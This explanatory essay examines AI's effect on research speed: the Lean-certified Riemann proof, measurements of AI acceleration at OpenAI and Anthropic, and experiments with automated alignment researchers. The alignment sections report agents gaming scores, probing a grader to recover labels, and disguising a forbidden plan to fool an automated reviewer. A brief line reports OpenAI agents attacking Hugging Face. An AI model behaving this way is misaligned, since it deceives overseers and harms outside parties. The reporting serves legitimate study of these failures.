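The third test guards against a changed definition or an extra axiom in the 17 million lines, and the fourth guards against faults in Lean itself. Lean's kernel has had at least one bug that could have let it accept a false proof, and the developers fixed it within four hours of finding it. Compiling the code takes about 100 gigabytes of memory, but one independent checker then verified the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

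This one-day agreement relied on years of earlier work. Volunteers began building Mathlib in 2017, and experts had checked its definitions long before anyone had a proof to test. AlphaFold's speed similarly depended on decades of earlier work. In the Riemann case, the slow work included agreeing on what the question was and how to judge an answer.

Researchers can still dispute who deserves credit for a result after a proof checker has verified it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described his and Alpöge's progress on the problem only hours earlier, and that Lean, a proof checker, played a major role in both projects. Jobs and grants depend on credit, so disputes over it could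 make researchers less willing to share unfinished ideas.

### Accepting a result without understanding it

Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof before anyone had explained it to them. Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Five days after the release, there was still no complete human explanation, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, had not recognized the proof, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

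Some uses of a result don't depend on understanding it. Number theorists have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they could drop that assumption as soon as the hypothesis was proved. But to adapt the proof's ideas to a new problem, a mathematician has to know why they work.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a field that accepted results quickly and then declined. As a young mathematician, William Thurston proved many of the most important theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. His colleagues believed the results but began advising students to stay away from the field. The papers were hard to follow, and newcomers had few prominent theorems left to prove and get credit for. Thurston thought plenty of good questions remained, and that neighbouring areas would have moved faster if people had kept working on foliations. Narayanan and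 Kapoor fear that AI could cause the same kind of decline in many fields at once.

AI companies expect the gap between proving and understanding to grow. Thang Luong, a researcher interviewed in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), predicts "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. AI could also help mathematicians understand these results by shortening proofs and explaining them to readers with different backgrounds. Narayanan and Kapoor report that mathematicians find such tools more exciting than tools that prove theorems.

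The Riemann case is only indirect evidence about how fast a field can mature. Mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on the question's importance and on what would count as an answer. A field that has not reached normal science lacks that agreement. The one-day certification therefore cannot show that AI would shorten the time fields take to reach normal science, which the generational view puts at 30 to 40 years.

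### Will AI produce more than researchers can check?

The number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed level or slowed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is likely to widen this gap, and compare it to adding lanes to a highway when the queue is at the toll booth. They also report that in 1970, about 90% of Nobel-winning discoveries had appeared in the previous 20 years, but by 2015 only half had. Either major discoveries have become rarer, or scientists take longer to agree that a discovery is important.

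Errors give scientists more to check. Narayanan and Kapoor cite mistakes in the use of machine learning that affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. A reader of their July 2025 essay objected that it deals with the AI of that time, while people who predict rapid progress have very different future systems in mind. Better AI may well make fewer errors, but it would not give scientists more hours to read.

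Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, tried to measure AI's effects on whole fields. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, of which about 311,000 used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. To compare the range of topics, the researchers used a language model to represent each paper's title and abstract as a point in a mathematical space, then measured how widely samples of papers spread out. The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range than the others.

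Hao and colleagues also found that papers building on the same earlier work cited each other 22% less often when that work used AI. This matters more for agreement than the small narrowing of topics, because researchers who ignore one another's follow-up work cannot easily resolve their differences. The study does not prove that AI caused either pattern, and most of its data predate language models. Hao and colleagues concede that a narrower focus could help scientists replicate results and find practical solutions to central problems.

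Two other studies suggest the opposite. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) scored the creativity of more than a million papers by combining novelty with citations. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that AlphaFold drew biologists towards neglected proteins. Basic research on proteins without a known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Hao and colleagues link the narrowing to scientists' preference for topics with plenty of data. AlphaFold may have had the opposite effect because it supplied data where there had been none.

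Google DeepMind's researchers, writing in July 2026, see checking as the new bottleneck in most of science, because AI agents make hypotheses far easier to produce than to test. For example, the microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how certain bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics. When Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent, it produced five possible explanations in two days and ranked the correct one first. He knew it was correct only because his laboratory had already done the experiments. If the team had started with that explanation, they would have saved years of searching but would still have had to test it.

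Better hypotheses can ease this bottleneck by reducing the number of failed tests. Gary Peltz at Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and the AI system Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked the scarring, while neither of Peltz's helped. Five drugs are far too few for a reliable comparison, but if AI often improved drug choices this much, the same laboratories could reach conclusions sooner.

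### Can AI do more of the checking?

AI could also do some of the reviewing, which might shorten the months that papers wait for review. Google DeepMind proposes that journals and funders let reviewers use AI agents openly, starting with objective tasks such as finding errors. Many journals and funders now ban reviewers from using AI, and reviewers often use it in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor, despite their doubts, also support using AI to find errors, and mention two projects that already scan papers for flaws.

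There is less evidence that such help improves people's judgement. *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial with 50 students to see whether AI feedback helps them spot major problems in research. The trial will also record whether the feedback raises false alarms or leads students to repeat the AI's mistakes.

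Yao and colleagues warn that AI agents built on the same model and reading the same sources can reach a false consensus because they share biases. If a hundred such agents review a paper and approve it, their approval may provide little more evidence than one agent's. They could quickly agree on something false, as most astronomers in 1500 agreed that the Sun orbits the Earth.

Researchers can reduce this danger by agreeing on a test before they know who will pass it. In *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, Channing and Ghosh (2025) argue that social obstacles often limit AI's value to science more than technical ones do. They credit much of the success in protein structure prediction to the field's regular competition, which gave everyone the same clear problem and scoring method. Buzzard's four questions had a similar role for the Riemann proof. AI can run such tests quickly,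 but a community first has to accept that they measure the right thing.

### How much agreement does alignment need?

A developer can adopt an alignment method once its own staff are convinced that it helps. Anthropic, for example, already monitors its models with tools that translate their internal activity into text, although interpretability researchers still disagree about how networks represent concepts. In the 30-year example, the whole field takes six years to agree. If a developer needed only one year to convince its staff, AI would bring the total down to 7.2 years instead of 12.2.

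However, the method protects only that developer's systems. A competitor that doubts the method, or finds it too expensive, can release a dangerous model anyway. The developer also judges its own evidence and has a commercial reason to decide early that the evidence is good enough. Outside reviewers could correct for this, though they may also miss errors in alignment work.

Common standards need wider agreement, but not necessarily on theory. American states had different rules for steam boilers until a society of mechanical engineers published a common code in 1915, after decades of explosions. The engineers had to agree on details such as materials, thickness and safety valves. Alignment researchers might likewise agree on tests that every model should pass while still disputing what it means for a model to have a goal. AI could help by running each proposed test on many models and showing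 which tests give consistent results.

Governments can also make some laws before experts agree. They can require developers to test their models and publish the results while researchers still argue about what the results mean. A law that forbids releasing unsafe models depends more on expert agreement, because someone has to decide which models are unsafe, and a company that disputes the decision can find experts to support it.

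A research community may find it hardest to agree that existing methods are inadequate and that development should slow down. AI could test every known method on the same set of models within days, which would settle many disputes about how well they work on those models. Researchers would still disagree about whether the results will hold for much more capable systems, and a decision to slow down may depend mainly on that question.

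## How much has AI sped up research on AI capabilities?

Capabilities research is the easiest to measure of all the fields that AI might speed up, because the work happens on computers, the results show up in test scores, and the companies that do it keep records of how their staff use AI.

People often confuse four measures of AI's effect on capabilities research. Agent activity is how much work AI agents attempt, counted in hours, code or money. Task success is how often they complete what a researcher asked for. Researcher productivity is how much faster a person works with AI than without it. Overall progress is how quickly the resulting models improve, compared with the pace before AI helped. Agent activity can rise a lot while overall progress hardly changes if the agents often fail or researchers are waiting for something agents cannot provide.

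### Agent activity at OpenAI

By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of the human research staff, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. In August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth of researchers used more than $7,000.

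OpenAI's August figure counted the time agents spent running, and an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) nevertheless described the figure as three days of research output for every day that people work.

In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its computing power also grew significantly over that period, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents.

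OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Output in every phase grew between January and August. Code was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs have grown notably since then. High-level planning remained a very small share. As the agents' output grew, attendance fell at sessions that several teams held to help colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

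### How often do agents succeed?

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to check how often agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, with difficulty judged by how long a person would have needed for the task. The figures cover only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine.

Suppose a researcher spends no time on the tasks an agent completes successfully and does every failed task from scratch. If agents succeed at a quarter of the work, it goes 1.3 times as fast, and if they succeed at half, it goes twice as fast. The real speedup is smaller if researchers spend a long time on instructions and checking, and larger if an agent that needs one correction still does most of the task. OpenAI found in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one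 human intervention.

The tasks have also changed. OpenAI notes that researchers now hand over longer and higher-level work than they did in January, so the success rates for January and July may cover different kinds of task. The rates understate agents' improvement if the tasks became harder, and overstate it if researchers learned which tasks suit agents.

METR avoids this problem by testing models on a large, fixed set of tasks that people have also done. It rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the plot with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

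Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update showed some capabilities still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, for example, its staff found none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers cannot easily train models on such tasks because computers cannot check the answers automatically.

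The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is a reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow.

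### Do researchers know how much faster they work?

In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects with and without the AI tools of the time. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date. In a February report on a follow-up, METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much.

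Many developers refused to take part in the follow-up because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. And it could not reliably measure how long a task took when a developer was running several agents at once.

The original trial still gives a reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. When Anthropic published a survey suggesting that its Claude Mythos model made staff four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) similarly criticized a survey on an earlier model because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer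 as a "no".

Counting output avoids relying on opinion but ignores quality. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain for this reason. METR argues in a note that eight times as much code plausibly means researchers are more than twice as productive.

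### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

The best evidence on overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks on it, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and AI use. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

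METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR fitted one trend to the scores from before October 2025 and another to the scores since then.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
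|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

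Including unreleased models changes the result a lot. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that public models alone could suggest a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. Newer internal models' scores make that hard to believe, but a single jump combined with a smaller acceleration is still possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace fits quite well.

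Readers cannot check most of METR's case. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what limits the research. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR criticised the redactions, though it acknowledges that it could lose access in future by criticising a company's redactions.

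Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August, the company said in the public version of its Risk Report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR reviewed the private version and calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

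### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train each model was not the cause. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

One possible cause is a change in how developers train models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up, and linked this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Scores for these models rose two to three times as fast as for others. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, a little past the middle of METR's baseline period. If a new training method doubles a company's pace halfway through such a period, the average pace over the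 period is 1.5 times the old pace. The new pace is then a third faster than the average, even if AI agents contribute nothing. If the method triples the pace, the new pace is 50% faster than the average.

The change of method could therefore explain a substantial part of the measured doubling. Anthropic removed some material, including METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. The public does know that METR thought AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. Researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. Test scores would not reflect these contributions immediately, because capabilities lag behind the research that produces them, as METR (2026) noted in July.

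### Why might doubled progress require much faster researchers?

Ajeya Cotra thinks doubling the overall rate of progress is a bigger change than it sounds. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment or see the unredacted version.

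A model's capability grows both because developers use more training compute and because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. Let a be the growth that comes from training compute and b the growth that comes from algorithms. Doubling the total means raising b to a + 2b, so

required speed-up in algorithmic progress = 2 + a/b

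If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms contributed twice as much as compute, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a factor of 2.5 to 3 for a full doubling, and widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the doubling itself is uncertain.

Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, and that progress is proportional to the square root of each. With the same number of experiments, labour then has to speed up 4 to 9 times for progress to speed up 2 to 3 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate for labour to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report working about 12 times as fast with internal models. This is close to Cotra's estimate, but self-reports are too unreliable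 to confirm it.

A tenfold speed-up of this kind would be like each researcher doing everything, from reading to typing, ten times as fast. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring more people, no matter how many. If the estimate is right, AI can shorten serial time, at least in a field where most steps happen on a computer.

The speed-up needed to double overall progress depends on how much of past growth came from algorithms. If algorithms supplied 90% of it, they would need to improve only 2.1 times as fast as before. Research labour would then have to speed up about 4.5 times, not counting the effect of ideas becoming harder to find.

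A shortage of computing power for experiments could raise the estimate again. Under both Cotra's square-root formula and MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, extra labour can make up for any such shortage. But if labour and experiments were as hard to substitute for each other as inputs are in the median research field, even infinitely fast researchers could only double algorithmic progress with the same experiments. A larger gain would have to come partly from more computing power or a new training method.

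### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, provided the speedup is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic told investors in early November that it might reach this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. In Cotra's simplest extrapolation, if each improvement in AI keeps speeding up work on the next, AI would be far more capable than any human within a year.

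Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, expects a more gradual change. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than it is now to sustain itself. As an illustration, if each unit of improvement helped researchers find only another 0.1 to 0.2 units, the gains would shrink with each round and total 1.1 to 1.25 units, including the first. Progress would be faster than without AI but would still depend on growing amounts of money and computing power.

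When the essay appeared in September, Naam also argued that the data showed no runaway acceleration. METR's assessment six weeks later weakens the case that little had changed, because it included internal models that Naam could not have seen. The assessment also surprised Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who, according to Mowshowitz, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But a doubling does not show that the feedback can sustain itself, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing and the public evidence covers a single year. Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment as finding no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

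Naam returned to the subject in November with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which used new data from OpenAI and Google to compare time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with how AI performs on real work inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Errors in timing the human testers might change a horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is far too small to explain these gaps. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and success on them is harder to define.

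This gap need not last. If horizons on real work also doubled every four months, they would grow 32-fold in 20 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October, so the gap was widening. The response to Naam is more convincing about overall progress than about tasks, because Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast even though AI remains far less capable at real research than its benchmark scores suggest.

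Safety problems may also limit the pace. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI progress to be "increasingly" limited by how far developers can trust their monitoring. A company could ignore this limit, but faster researchers would not remove it.

### A speed-up factor of about 1.8

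If progress at Anthropic doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution alone made progress 1.8 times as fast. Applying the same 80% to METR's low and high values of 1.3 and 3 gives a range of 1.2 to 2.6. This is the most useful figure available for capabilities research, but it covers one company over one year, and only the well-specified tasks that benchmarks measure. OpenAI has reported no comparable figure, and warns that overall progress will probably increase less than its measures of activity.

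| Measure | Company | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent activity | OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday |
| Agent activity | Anthropic | 8 times as much code per engineer as in 2024 |
| Task success | OpenAI | Over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention |
| Researcher productivity | Anthropic | About 12 times by staff's own account, about 10 by Cotra's calculation |
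| Overall progress due to AI | Anthropic | About 1.8 times |

The choice of measure can change a forecast far more than the uncertainty within any one measure. Dividing 30 years by the eightfold rise in code gives less than four years, while dividing by 1.8 gives almost 17.

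## What has AI done so far in alignment research?

There is no public estimate of how much AI has sped up alignment research, as there is for capabilities research at Anthropic (a factor of 1.8). The evidence comes instead from experiments in which AI agents work on an alignment problem largely by themselves. Anthropic published two such experiments in 2026. It calls the agents automated alignment researchers because they propose methods, run experiments and analyse the results.

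### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to train AI systems whose answers they cannot reliably judge, because the systems are more capable than they are. Researchers can study a small version of this problem now by using a weak AI model in place of the people. The weak model labels a set of examples, with some errors, and a stronger model is trained on those labels. At worst, the strong model reproduces the errors and performs no better than the weak one, but ideally it learns the intended task and performs much better.

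The score for this problem is the "performance gap recovered":

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model's labels, "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is 60% and the ceiling is 80%. A student of 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points between them, which gives a score of 0.23. A student of 79.4% scores 0.97.

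A computer can calculate this score without anyone judging the research, so the problem is an outcome-gradable task. Most alignment problems can't be graded this way, and Anthropic chose this one partly because it suits automation so well.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had two small open models judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. The team then gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace, that shared findings and code. The agents never received the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server that returned a score. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents' best method scored 0.97. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

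Most of the winning ideas were simple enough for the researchers to follow. One method, which scored 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best matched how the strong model already grouped similar examples. Several successful ideas came from directions the researchers had expected to fail.

These figures do not give a speed-up factor. The two researchers stopped at 0.23, so nobody knows how long people would have needed to reach 0.97. They also worked fewer hours than the agents, about 112 in total if they worked eight hours a day, compared with 800. The agents started with the code for the researchers' methods. The five days also exclude the time people spent building the test, which Wen and colleagues say took substantial effort.

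### Did the methods work elsewhere?

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' best ideas to mathematics and coding problems, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The top idea scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, and the coding score was still twice the human baseline, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second idea scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the student model worse at coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

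The researchers also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The idea had scored 0.78 on the small models, but it improved Sonnet 4's results by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they got too little information from the larger model because they let it answer with only a single letter. No such method has yet worked at full scale, though one attempt with one idea is weak evidence about whether any can.

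The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Others trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that scored highest. Some worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up.

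None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work. The team disqualified the cheating entries it detected, but agents could still use the test scores to guide their search as often as they liked. The score of 0.97 is therefore probably slightly too high, and the results in mathematics and coding are better evidence that the top idea works.

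### Ten alignment failures

The second experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested whether agents could fix ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already know how to measure. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model that showed the behaviour. An agent read earlier work, wrote a short description of a method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks.

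Chen and colleagues scored each method on each benchmark by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together, so a method got zero overall if it failed to improve the model on any one of the benchmarks. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

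For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research proposed 30 methods covering seven of the failures. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of the study, includes results for each failure. The figures below for the human-proposed methods measure only safety, even where a method damaged other abilities.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by agents | Gap closed by best human idea |
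|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed score instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | Contradicts its own beliefs under pressure | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with harmful requests that come in disguise | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 0% |
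| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57% | No ideas |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | No ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | No ideas |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 12% |

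For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They did better in almost every comparison under Petri, the automated auditing tool.

The methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, which the safety scores don't measure. The check used so few questions that it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues described the methods as preserving general capability in the first version of the study, then changed this to "largely preserving" in the revised one.

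The comparison with people also favours the agents. Each researcher had up to eight hours to write down a method but never saw its score, so they couldn't use the result to improve it. The agents tried about 150 methods for each failure, and only the best one counted. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. An error of that size could explain over half of the agents' 14-point lead on deception, but very little of their 57-point lead on jailbreaks.

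On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips it used for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues see the comparison as support for dividing the work rather than as a direct contest. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would find promising methods, and people would then refine those methods.

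Detected cheating was less common than the first experiment's reports might suggest. A second AI model reviewed the record of every attempt, and the researchers excluded 39 of 1,601 (2.4%). In two thirds of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents made their training data imitate the benchmarks' format or disguised a forbidden plan so that an automated reviewer would approve it. Only one excluded attempt had reached the top three for the failure it addressed. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the same check might miss more cheating by agents that were.

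### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In most of the August study, a very capable model improved much smaller ones. It is harder for a model to align its more capable successor. To test this, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable and had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training examples but could not change the training method.

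The AI tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is the most practical result so far because it concerns a product people use. But the same kind of audit was used both to guide the search and to evaluate the result, and the early model had already received some training relevant to alignment. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last after further training on other tasks.

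Other groups have started to automate safety work in similar ways. *ReSI* (2026) describes a loop in which agents repeatedly look for a model's weaknesses and train against them, and every update is accepted or rejected using the same fixed test. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 12 hours and one graphics card to restore safe behaviour to a model whose safety training had been removed. The agent could test its work on 338 questions as often as it liked, and the pair held back another 337 for a final test. In both projects, people set the test in advance and let the agents work out how to train the model.

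### Do the agents need people to set directions?

The results of the two Anthropic experiments seem to conflict on this point. In the first, Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine, given no starting points, soon converged on a few approaches. It still scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline but well short of the first team's 0.97.

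In the August study, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a method that one of the human researchers had proposed and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets of runs did about equally well. For jailbreaks, they also gave each of the five agents in a team a different human idea. This made the team's methods more varied at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, by less than the margin of error.

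What the people supplied helps reconcile these results. Vague hints kept the agents working in different directions while leaving them free to work out the details. When people supplied a complete method, the agents had something to build on and soon moved towards whatever scored best. Wen and colleagues had seen signs of this during development, when agents that began with a long list of specific ideas did much worse than agents with vague directions.

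The August agents also started with a survey of published methods, which makes additional human guidance less valuable. On sycophancy, 98% of their attempts used a single published technique. The test shows that the agents did not need an experienced researcher to choose where they started on the seven well-studied failures it covered, though they might on a problem with no literature. It cannot show that human ideas are unnecessary because, as Chen and colleagues point out, both groups read the same human research.

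### Searching for methods after a measure exists

In both experiments, the agents sped up the search for a method that scores well, but they began after people had decided what the problem was and how to score an answer. For the August study, people had to find several benchmarks for each failure and decide which side effects would disqualify a method. They also read about 25 examples from each benchmark and 25 of the model's responses to check that the labels were right and that the test provoked the intended behaviour.

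Past fields spent a lot of time trying out methods. Automated researchers might have shortened the 26 years between the first protein prediction competition and AlphaFold 2, but only by speeding up that work. They could not have shortened the decades before the competition, when researchers had no agreed way to compare predictions.

Suppose, for illustration, that it takes a year to deal with a new alignment failure, with four months to build a good measure, six to find a method and two to check that the method works in a real product. If AI agents cut the six months to a week, the whole job would take just over six months, so it would go nearly twice as fast. Even if they found a method instantly, it would still take six months. To go faster, AI would also have to help build the measure or do the final check.

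Longer searches may not help much either. In one of the August study's larger runs, 12 agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a 72-billion-parameter model. They found their best acceptable solution 80 hours before the end, and the next 112 submissions were no better.

### Why the measures become the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that designing evaluations is replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. The August study supports this, because small changes to the measure greatly changed what the agents found.

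When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one prompt injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 71% of the gap there. On two benchmarks it had not seen, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made results 12% worse on the other. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also made almost no average gain on the others. Chen and colleagues could not tell in advance which benchmark would lead to methods that work more widely, so they recommend using as many as possible.

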